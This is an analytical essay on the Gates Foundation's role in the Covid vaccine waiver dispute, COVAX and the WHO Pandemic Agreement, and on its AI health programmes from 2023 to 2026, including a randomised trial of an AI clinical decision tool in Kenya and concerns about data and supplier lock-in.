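On 5 May Tai went against Gates and announced that the United States would support a waiver for Covid vaccines, though not for the tests and treatments that India and South Africa had included. The next day the foundation's chief executive, Mark Suzman, said it was "supportive of a narrow waiver during the pandemic". Cheney reported that the surges in India and Brazil and the lack of vaccines in Africa had led the foundation to reconsider. But those conditions had existed for weeks, and the foundation changed its position only after the American announcement. Suzman's statement is not evidence that Gates himself had changed his mind.

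### What the WTO agreed in June 2022

The WTO decides by consensus, so the American announcement only opened a negotiation. Members adopted a decision on 17 June 2022, more than 13 months after the foundation had changed its position. Under the WTO's *Draft Ministerial Decision on the TRIPS Agreement* (2022), a developing country may authorise a firm to make a patented Covid vaccine without the owner's consent, and for five years the firm may export any share of its output to other developing countries. The export rule was new, but most of the rest restated powers that governments already had. A footnote encouraged developing countries that could already make Covid vaccines to promise not to use the decision, although they were best placed to use it.

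People disagreed about whether the WTO decision counted as a waiver. The Congressional Research Service's *World Trade Organization* (2022) calls it a patent-related waiver. The Max Planck Institute for Innovation and Competition's *Position Statement on the Decision of the WTO Ministerial Conference* (2022) concludes that it waived no intellectual property rights as such. The second description is more accurate, because governments must still use compulsory licensing and trade secrets stay protected.

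No WTO member had used the decision by September 2023, according to Knowledge Ecology International (2023), an American group that campaigns for wider access to medicines. In March 2024 members failed to agree on extending it to tests and treatments. The biotechnology industry says this proves the measure was unnecessary, since companies had made more than 11 billion doses in 2021 (Bio.News' *WTO Ministerial ends, no expansion of COVID IP waiver*). Campaigners say it was too narrow to be worth using. The lack of use fits both explanations, but the decision may also have come too late, since the world's supply of Covid vaccines had overtaken demand by mid-2022.

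### Were patents the bottleneck?

Gates was probably right that no approved vaccine factory stood idle, but factories that made other injectable drugs might have switched to vaccines. In *Pharmaceutical manufacturers across Asia, Africa and Latin America* (2021), Prabhala and Alsalhani identified more than 100 firms that they judged capable of making mRNA vaccines, the type that Pfizer and Moderna sold. According to Human Rights Watch's *Experts Identify 100 Plus Firms to Make Covid-19 mRNA Vaccines* (2021), these companies' sterile injectables plants had passed inspection by European or American regulators or by WHO.

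The list is good evidence that the factories were clean and well run, but not that the firms could have started production the next month. The MSF Access Campaign, run by the medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières, had earlier estimated that an existing African plant could reach up to 100 million doses a year within ten months. That estimate depended on a vaccine maker's cooperation, so nobody tested it. Human Rights Watch itself asked the American and German governments to press companies to transfer their technology, which is close to what Elias called the main problem.

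The closest thing to an experiment in waiving patents began in October 2020, when Moderna announced that it would not enforce its Covid patents during the pandemic, but no other firm brought a copy to market in 2021. WHO backed a hub in South Africa to learn how to make mRNA vaccines and teach others. The hub's scientists produced a laboratory-scale copy of Moderna's vaccine in early 2022, without the company's help. Medicines Law & Policy says companies refused to share their know-how with the hub, and cites reporting in the *BMJ* that some tried to undermine it.

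A lack of know-how probably held back mRNA vaccine production in 2021 more than patents did. This supports Gates's diagnosis but weakens his conclusion that little more could be done, because companies were choosing to withhold that know-how. The safety argument is weaker still, because a waiver would have suspended only intellectual property rules, and drug regulators could still have refused to approve an unsafe copy.

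Even a modest increase in vaccine production could have mattered. An adviser to Belgium's prime minister said the government thought the waiver might raise production by at most 10 percent. Ten percent of the industry's 11 billion doses for 2021 would be 1.1 billion, more than the main international scheme for poorer countries delivered that year. But the estimate was a guess by a government that opposed the waiver, and rich countries might have bought many of the extra doses. Patents probably mattered more for treatments, since drugs are generally easier to copy than vaccines, but the American proposal left treatments out.

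### Did Gates block the waiver?

James Love, the director of Knowledge Ecology International, told Cheney that Gates had "asked everyone to block the TRIPS waiver". Gates certainly argued against it, and few private citizens could have made their case in person to Tai, the US trade representative. But their meeting, the best-documented use of that access, did not persuade her, and she backed a waiver eight days later.

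The Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *Who killed the vaccine waiver?* (2022), a joint investigation with Politico, drew on internal documents and interviews with dozens of people. It blames the European Union, Britain and Switzerland for opposing the plan, drug companies for lobbying against it, and the United States for doing little after its announcement. It does not mention Gates. The article discloses that the foundation helps fund the Bureau's global health project and says that funders have no say over its content. This funding is a reason for some caution, but other accounts name the same opponents. Shashikant (2023), a critic of the final decision, attributes its limits to the EU insisting on compulsory licences and the United States insisting that it cover only vaccines.

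The drug industry also met with the British government far more often than the foundation did. The Bureau counted more than 360 industry meetings from January 2020 to March 2022, including 11 with Boris Johnson, the prime minister. That is about ten times the number of high-level British meetings recorded for the foundation from 2020 to 2023, although the meetings were counted differently.

Even lobbying by drug companies may not have changed many governments' positions. The Belgian adviser said that in April 2021 a lobbyist for Johnson & Johnson's drug arm warned that the company might review its research spending if Belgium supported the waiver. The company denied that the conversation took place, and the adviser said the warning made no difference because Belgium was already opposed. Governments with large drug industries had their own reasons to oppose the waiver. At a private meeting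 in November 2021, the European Commission warned member states that if they accepted intellectual property as a problem for Covid, they would soon face the same demand for other products.

The timing also weakens the claim that Gates was decisive. If his opposition, or the foundation's, had been holding the waiver back, the talks should have moved faster after 6 May 2021. Instead, the EU held out, and the final text resembled its counter-proposal. It is harder to dismiss the narrower charge that Gates may have made it easier for governments to refuse, though they would very likely have refused anyway. In the first seven months of the dispute, when vaccines were scarcest, he was the best-known figure in global health and was telling the public that patents were not the problem.

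### COVAX and who ran the Covid response

The foundation had more influence over COVAX, the main alternative to the waiver, which was designed to buy vaccines for rich and poor countries together and share them fairly. WHO ran COVAX with Gavi, the vaccine alliance that the foundation helped to launch, and the Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations (CEPI), which funds vaccines against new diseases. The foundation had set up CEPI in 2017 with the governments of Norway and India, the Wellcome Trust and the World Economic Forum. Governments paid for most of COVAX, so the complaint that public money went through organisations that voters and recipient countries could not control is better founded than the common criticism that these bodies are privately funded.

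COVAX aimed to deliver two billion doses in 2021. Gavi's chief executive, Seth Berkley, had promised the doses would reach countries "rich or poor – at the same time", as quoted in ImpactAlpha's *Linchpin of Gates Foundation’s health strategies*. COVAX delivered 910 million, according to de Bengy Puyvallée and Storeng (2022), in *COVAX, vaccine donations and the politics of global vaccine inequity*. By the end of 2021, 8.5 percent of people in low-income countries had received a dose, compared with more than three-quarters in high-income countries.

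Rich governments caused much of the shortfall. They signed contracts with manufacturers before COVAX had the money to do so, then promised to donate their surplus and sent it late. By the end of 2021 the United States had delivered 43 percent of its pledge and Britain 22 percent. More than half of the doses donated to COVAX that year arrived in the last six weeks of the year, and many would expire within months. No private foundation could have forced those governments to deliver. De Bengy Puyvallée and Storeng nevertheless fault COVAX's design because it relied on voluntary promises and had no way to enforce them.

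Poor countries had little say in that design. *‘I Think From the Beginning, the Ambitions Were Compromised’* (Nunes, Mckee and colleagues, 2025) draws on 109 documents and interviews with 23 people from universities, charities, companies and global health bodies. Before Gavi launched the fund for poorer countries in June 2020, it consulted the Gates Foundation, the World Bank and the consultancy McKinsey, among others. The countries due to receive the vaccines were left out of those early talks. They and civil society groups joined COVAX's governance only that October. This is firmer evidence of the foundation's influence than anything in the waiver dispute, although it doesn't show that the foundation made the decisions.

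Even so, interviewees saw Gavi and CEPI as a natural choice because they had experience in buying and developing vaccines, donors trusted them, and WHO was short of money and capacity. Some also defended the concessions to rich countries as necessary to get them to join. These are fair explanations for the form COVAX took in a hurry, but they don't explain why it could not have given recipients seats in June, which would have taken little time.

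CEPI's policy on access to vaccines is a clearer case of private interests prevailing. Under its early rules, CEPI asked the companies it funded to disclose what a vaccine cost, and it could take over a project if the developer failed to deliver. After drug companies objected, CEPI removed most references to prices. KFF Health News quotes Médecins Sans Frontières calling this "an alarming step backwards". CEPI replied that the first policy had always been interim and that its commitment to fair access had not changed. KFF Health News does not report the foundation taking a side.

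### The Pandemic Agreement

WHO's member states adopted a Pandemic Agreement on 20 May 2025. Its provisions on technology transfer call for governments to promote the sharing of know-how "as mutually agreed", which a footnote defines as willingly undertaken. A company could therefore refuse to teach another manufacturer, as vaccine makers refused the South African hub, without breaking any rule in the agreement. Elias had favoured voluntary transfer in 2021, but so had the drug industry and several of the governments that negotiated the text, so the agreement's similar position is weak evidence of the foundation's influence.

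The agreement makes a stronger promise about access to the products themselves. Countries would quickly share samples and genetic data of dangerous pathogens. In return, participating manufacturers would aim to give WHO access to 20 percent of the vaccines, tests and treatments they produce during a pandemic, at least half of it as a donation. The agreement cannot open for signature until members adopt an annex setting out how this exchange works.

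WHO members missed their first deadline for agreeing on the pandemic agreement's annex on pathogen access and benefit-sharing (PABS), and on 22 May 2026 WHO's assembly extended the talks by a year (Buder, 2026, *PABS Annex to the WHO Pandemic Agreement*). African states and the EU then proposed rival models. Both include binding contracts, but they differ on where samples and data should be kept and when a company's obligations begin. Members also disagree over whether the annex should contain complete standard contracts or only minimum terms, with WHO negotiating the rest with each manufacturer. More than 80 states, mostly developing countries, had submitted draft contracts by December 2025.

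Developing countries pressed again for binding contracts in September 2026, according to *Developing Countries Unite Over Need For Binding Contracts With Pharma* (Cullinan, 2026). After COVAX, they have good reason to distrust pledges. The same round of talks ended without consensus even on the definition of a pathogen with pandemic potential, according to *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations* (Ramakrishnan, 2026). In November, WHO member states recommitted to finishing the annex by May 2027.

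## The foundation's AI programmes and their critics, 2023 to 2026

The foundation chooses its own AI projects and partners, so critics can hold it directly responsible for them, whereas governments made the main decisions in the vaccine dispute. It began in August 2023 with $5 million for nearly 50 projects, at up to $100,000 each, according to the Gates Foundation's *AI for Equity*. The grants were for testing large language models (LLMs), the type of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, in poorer countries.

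In January 2026 the foundation and OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, announced Horizon1000. It aims to bring AI tools to 1,000 primary care clinics in Africa and the communities around them by 2028, starting in Rwanda (Fortune, 2026). Jerving (2026) reported in *Low-resource nations may leapfrog wealthier ones in using AI for health* that the commitment is "up to $50 million" in money, technology and technical support. That is at most $50,000 per clinic, some of it in OpenAI's technology rather than cash.

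In May the foundation and Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, pledged $200 million over four years for health, education and other fields. Anthropic's half consists of technical support and credits for using Claude (George, 2026, *Without an Exit Plan, AI Partnerships Risk Becoming the New Tied Aid*). In September the foundation committed at least $1 billion over two years to AI tools for health workers, farmers and teachers, according to *Gates Foundation bets $1B on AI to boost global health* (Bishop, 2026). If spent evenly, that is about $500 million a year, equal to less than 6 percent of the foundation's 2026 budget.

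The Gates Foundation's *Goalkeepers 2026 Report* (2026) makes the case for this spending. It argues that if development is left to the market, "AI will be designed by and for the richest people ...". Gates had made a similar argument in Rwanda in July, warning that health inequalities would deepen if AI reached Africa only after it had benefited richer countries, according to allAfrica's *Bill Gates Urges Early AI Rollout in Africa to Narrow Health Gap* (2026). The history of vaccines partly supports him, since new ones often took years to reach poor countries. But delaying a product causes deaths only if the product works, and almost nobody had tested these products where the foundation wants to use them.

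### The techno-solutionism charge

Critics of the 2023 grants accused the foundation of techno-solutionism, or treating social and political problems as ones that a technical product can solve. *The Gates Foundation's new AI initiative* (Shaffer, Alenichev and Faure, 2023), an editorial in *BMJ Global Health*, argues that global health inequities have historical and political roots and that the foundation has long responded to them with "magic bullet" technology. The foundation's grants to WHO, which mostly passed over health systems, fit that description. Still, a problem with political causes can have a partly technical remedy. Measles vaccines, for example, prevent deaths in countries where poverty and bad government persist.

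The objection applies more strongly to AI than to vaccines, because medical advice does little without treatment. A vaccine protects a child once a nurse has injected it, but an AI tool that spots a likely heart defect helps only if the family can reach a specialist and somebody pays for the surgery. *Building health systems capable of leveraging AI* (2025) adds that the people who control health technology often work far from the clinics, so they can produce sophisticated tools that do not suit local conditions.

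Suzman, the foundation's chief executive, accepts part of this criticism. He told Bishop that efficiencies from AI cannot make up for the billions that governments have cut from global health. That does not settle whether the same $1 billion would do more good if it were spent on nurses' salaries.

Shaffer and colleagues also argue that the "unfettered imposition" of LLMs on fragile and fragmented health systems risks doing far more harm than good. "Imposition" is too strong a word for grants that people apply for. The foundation asks for projects that are "locally driven and owned" in its call for African proposals, *Catalyzing Equitable Artificial Intelligence (AI) Use to Improve Global Health*. In an article Microsoft published in 2023, Trevor Mundel, the foundation's president of global health, wrote that an approach taking power away from local leaders would "inevitably fall short".

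These replies address who designs the tools, but the foundation had already decided to spend the money on AI. A team in Malawi that thought its clinics needed oxygen more than software could not use the programme's money to buy oxygen. This is ordinary agenda-setting, and open calls for proposals do not remove it.

Some African researchers have raised the same problem. Marlyn Faure, who wrote the 2023 editorial with two colleagues, works at the University of Cape Town. Bain and Njei (2025), in *Equitable intelligence for Africa*, connect health AI with older complaints about extractive research and unequal power over the agenda. Bain works at the African Population and Health Research Center in Nairobi. Two months after his article appeared, the centre became a partner in a fund for evaluating AI health tools, which the foundation partly finances. The partnership gives an African institution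 a say in which tools researchers test, but it also gives a critic's employer a reason not to offend the foundation.

In the editorial's last argument, about control, Shaffer and colleagues accept that new technology has often improved life for people who have access to it and control over its use, but they doubt that LLMs will spread those gains fairly. The foundation's programmes mainly address access. Control depends on who holds the data and who can change supplier, and the grants are less clear on both.

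### The trial in Kenya

Penda Health, a private chain of clinics in Nairobi, Kenya, worked with OpenAI on AI Consult, a tool that checks a clinician's notes for mistakes during a visit. Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support*, compared 39,849 visits in 15 clinics with and without it. Devex reported that visits with the tool had 16 percent fewer diagnostic errors and 13 percent fewer treatment errors. Even *Cognitive sovereignty and decolonial public health* (2026), a critique of AI in global health, grants that these figures appear to support the technology's promise. But nearly all the study's authors worked for Penda or OpenAI, and fewer errors do not necessarily make patients healthier.

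The foundation paid for a stricter test, a randomised trial in 16 Penda clinics from April to July 2025. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, by Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, reported the results in *Nature Medicine* in June 2026. The trial included 103 clinical officers, health workers who complete a three-year diploma and provide much of Kenya's primary care. The researchers randomly assigned 52 of them to use AI Consult and 51 to work without it. In AI Consult, OpenAI's GPT-4o read the notes as an officer typed and showed a green, yellow or red signal with suggestions, which the officer could ignore.

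The trial enrolled 9,691 patients. Interviewers phoned them 3 and 14 days after the visit. A panel of Kenyan family doctors, who did not know which group each patient was in, judged whether the treatment had failed. Failure included returning with unresolved symptoms, needing emergency care or a missed diagnosis.

Treatment failed for 2.2 percent of patients whose officer had the AI tool and 2.0 percent of those whose officer did not. After adjusting for differences between clinics and officers, Agweyu and colleagues estimated that the tool reduced the odds of failure by 23 percent, but the plausible range ran from a 45 percent reduction to an 8 percent increase. The raw failure rate was higher with the tool while the adjusted odds were lower, probably because the two groups were spread unevenly across the clinics. At one clinic, officers with the tool saw 329 of the 353 patients, and at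 another they saw 90 of 675.

The trial therefore did not show that the tool improved patients' health, though it could not rule out a small improvement. Agweyu and colleagues had designed it to detect a halving of treatment failures. They calculate that detecting a modest effect on deaths and hospital admissions would take more than 100,000 patients. No serious harm was traceable to the tool, but the trial was also too small to detect rare harms.

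Officers with AI Consult did keep better records. The panel was more likely to rate their diagnoses and treatment plans as appropriate, but there was no clear difference in how they prescribed antibiotics or malaria drugs, or in how they managed high blood pressure and child malnutrition. The model cost about four cents per patient, while spending on antibiotics fell by 15 cents. That is encouraging, but the four cents excludes the cost of the records system and of maintaining the tool.

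The panel's review of 1,000 red alerts, which warned of critical problems, is especially relevant to the charge of techno-solutionism. The panel rated 92 percent of the advice as mostly or definitely safe and appropriate, and 4 percent as unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. But officers followed the advice fully in only a fifth of cases and disregarded it in nearly a quarter. The panel considered their response unjustified 72 percent of the time. GPT-4o is far behind today's best models, so a repeat of the trial with a newer model might go better. But most of GPT-4o's advice was already sound, and a stronger model would not by itself get tired or rushed staff to act on it.

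Some benefits may be too rare for a trial of this size to detect. WNYC's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* describes a clinical officer in Nairobi who credits AI Consult with helping her catch an infant's heart defect. A specialist confirmed the diagnosis and started treatment. Bilal Mateen, one of the trial's authors, told epocrates that the tool clearly improves some decisions but that turning this into measurable benefit for patients is "much more challenging".

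It is also unclear what the result means for Horizon1000. Penda's clinics are urban and private, and the company regularly audits their care, which leaves less room for improvement than in a rural public clinic. A rural clinic is also less likely to have the electronic records, steady internet and laboratory that such a tool needs.

The foundation announced Horizon1000 five months before the trial's results appeared. Agweyu and colleagues had submitted their paper in December 2025, so the foundation may already have known the results. Either way, it committed to 1,000 clinics without good evidence that the tools improve health. In its defence, it had paid for a rigorous trial of the kind of product it promotes, and the researchers published disappointing results. They report that the funder had no role in the design, the analysis or the decision to publish. This counts against the suspicion,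 also raised in the dispute over health statistics, that the foundation buys flattering evidence.

In February 2026 the foundation joined the Novo Nordisk Foundation and Wellcome in a $60 million fund for locally led evaluations of AI health tools. The Gates Foundation's *Philanthropic Partnership Backs Country-Led Research to Guide the Use of AI* (2026) cites a count of 86 randomised trials of such tools between 2018 and 2023, only four of them in low- and middle-income countries. The fund promises to make all its findings freely available. It would be most useful if it tested Horizon1000's tools one at a time, because a single evaluation of the whole package would not show a health ministry which parts to keep. NPW suggested separate tests on a health information forum, in *Gates and OpenAI Team Up to Pilot AI Solutions*.

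### Access to health records

Critics also accuse AI programmes of data extraction, which means taking data from people or countries that have little control over it and benefit little from it. *Between the hype and harm*, a 2026 review of research on health AI in sub-Saharan Africa, describes concern that institutions in rich countries use African health data to develop products without sharing the benefits fairly. *Colonialism in the new digital health agenda* (2024) argues that investment by philanthropies and large companies is turning health knowledge from a public asset into a privately owned commodity.

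The clearest examples of outsiders getting access to health records involve the American government, not the foundation. By August 2026, 34 countries had signed health agreements with the United States, according to George. Uganda's gives American officials real-time access to nine national health data systems for seven years, although under its terms they should receive combined figures without personal identifiers. In October an appeal court let Kenya's government go ahead for now with a similar agreement while a legal challenge to its data provisions continued.

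The Kenyan trial is better evidence of how the foundation's own projects handle records. The clinics removed names, contact details and identity numbers before sending patients' information to an OpenAI model. Patients learned beforehand that staff would use an AI tool, and they gave written consent. An ethics committee approved the arrangements. The trial did not extract data secretly, but trials have stricter rules than everyday care. Patients at an ordinary clinic rarely sign a consent form for each piece of software, so the trial's safeguards will not automatically apply at Horizon1000's 1,000 clinics.

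### Language data

AI models often fail people because they have too little data in their languages. The Goalkeepers report warns that if a pregnant Malawian woman says her water has broken, a model could misread this as saying she has thrown away water. In September 2026 the foundation launched a coalition of 60 organisations, including Google, Anthropic and the OpenAI Foundation, to improve AI in neglected languages. It aims to reach more than three billion people in five years, according to ABC News' *Gates Foundation launches coalition for more representative language data sets for AI* (2026).

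In the same article, E.M. Lewis-Jong of the Mozilla Data Collective calls it an "original sin" that many AI tools were trained on language data scraped from the internet. Her organisation helps communities share recordings and texts on their own terms. She is criticising how companies built their models rather than the new coalition, but the coalition will have to decide what terms to offer the people whose speech it needs.

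The foundation's main answer to its critics is to release data openly. George reports that one of its directors told Reuters the language datasets from the Anthropic partnership would be free for anybody to use. A small Kenyan company could then use the same recordings as Google. The speakers would not gain control over the recordings, because Google could use them too, and it has far more computing power to turn them into a product. Restricting the data would give speakers more bargaining power but might leave them with worse translation for longer. Anthropic admits that its products lag behind in many African languages.

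Suzman said in September that the language coalition was still working out its governance. COVAX gave recipient countries seats only after others had settled its design. The coalition could avoid that mistake by giving communities a vote on consent, payment and permitted uses before it collects much more data.

### Lock-in and tied aid

A government may depend on one company even when the data is open. George compares AI credits with tied aid, under which donors required poor countries to spend aid money on the donor country's goods and services. The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, estimated that tying could raise a project's costs by 15 to 30 percent. No comparable figure exists for AI credits, so the size of any similar effect is unknown.

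Free credits can lead to lock-in, or dependence on a supplier because switching has become too costly. A ministry might start with Claude because it is free. Its staff learn to use it and its programmers build services around it, so by the time the credits run out, moving to another model means retraining people and rebuilding software. George accepts that a ministry with credits can still use a rival, but argues that the credits make one company's product the easy choice.

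The Kenyan trial suggests where the dependence might arise. AI Consult combines OpenAI's model with written instructions and a proprietary patient-records system. The instructions are public, so another developer could try them with a different model, though it would have to test the new combination. Replacing the records system would probably be much harder, so a government worried about lock-in should examine its contract for patient records as closely as its contract with an AI company.

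The same foundation director told Reuters that governments' fears of lock-in had shaped the Anthropic partnership's focus on public goods. The foundation also works with OpenAI, which gives it some bargaining power. But neither guarantees that a particular ministry can leave a provider on reasonable terms. The ministry would need to know the price after the credits end, how to get its data out and who would help it move.

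In February 2026, Anthropic announced a separate three-year agreement with Rwanda's government. George found that the announcement did not specify how the agreement handled data, later prices or exit rights. Anthropic and Rwanda made that agreement, so the foundation is not to blame for the gaps. But Horizon1000 is starting in Rwanda, and the foundation is also spending $7.5 million on an AI hub there. The foundation could publish exit terms for its own programmes and make them a condition of future partnerships.

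### Safeguards and conflicts of interest

The Associated Press's *Gates Foundation warns AI could widen inequality* (2026) describes the $1 billion pledge as money to expand access. The evaluation fund is much smaller, at $60 million, or 6 percent of the pledge, and three donors are sharing the cost. Evaluation also cannot replace regulation. Kenya's medical device regulator decided that AI Consult fell outside its remit, so ethics committees and research authorities oversaw the trial instead.

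Suzman told the Associated Press that governments must regulate AI's effects on cybersecurity and children's development, but that the language work should go "full speed ahead". In the Goalkeepers report, Gates calls the risks to jobs, security and institutions real and says he has written about them separately. Leaving regulation to governments is reasonable in principle, but many poor countries have few people who can inspect medical software. The foundation could help pay for inspectors without deciding what they approve.

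The foundation has also published principles for its AI work. One of its officials told Devex in 2023 that the aim was to avoid another technology that ignored the needs of the most vulnerable. Critics can quote the principles when a project falls short, but the principles provide little accountability because the foundation wrote them and no outsider can enforce them.

A more specific concern is Microsoft, which Gates co-founded and which has been a major investor in OpenAI since 2019. The 2011 study of the foundation's investments found that its conflict-of-interest policy then exempted Microsoft shares from disclosure. The trust that holds the endowment lists its American shares in quarterly public filings, but Gates, who left Microsoft's board in 2020, does not have to report his own. A programme worth at most $50 million could hardly affect the value of either holding. In the Kenyan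 trial, Penda had chosen OpenAI's model before OpenAI offered free computing credits. The case for disclosure rests mainly on public trust, and Gates could address it by publishing any stake he still has in companies that supply the foundation's AI programmes or invest in those suppliers.
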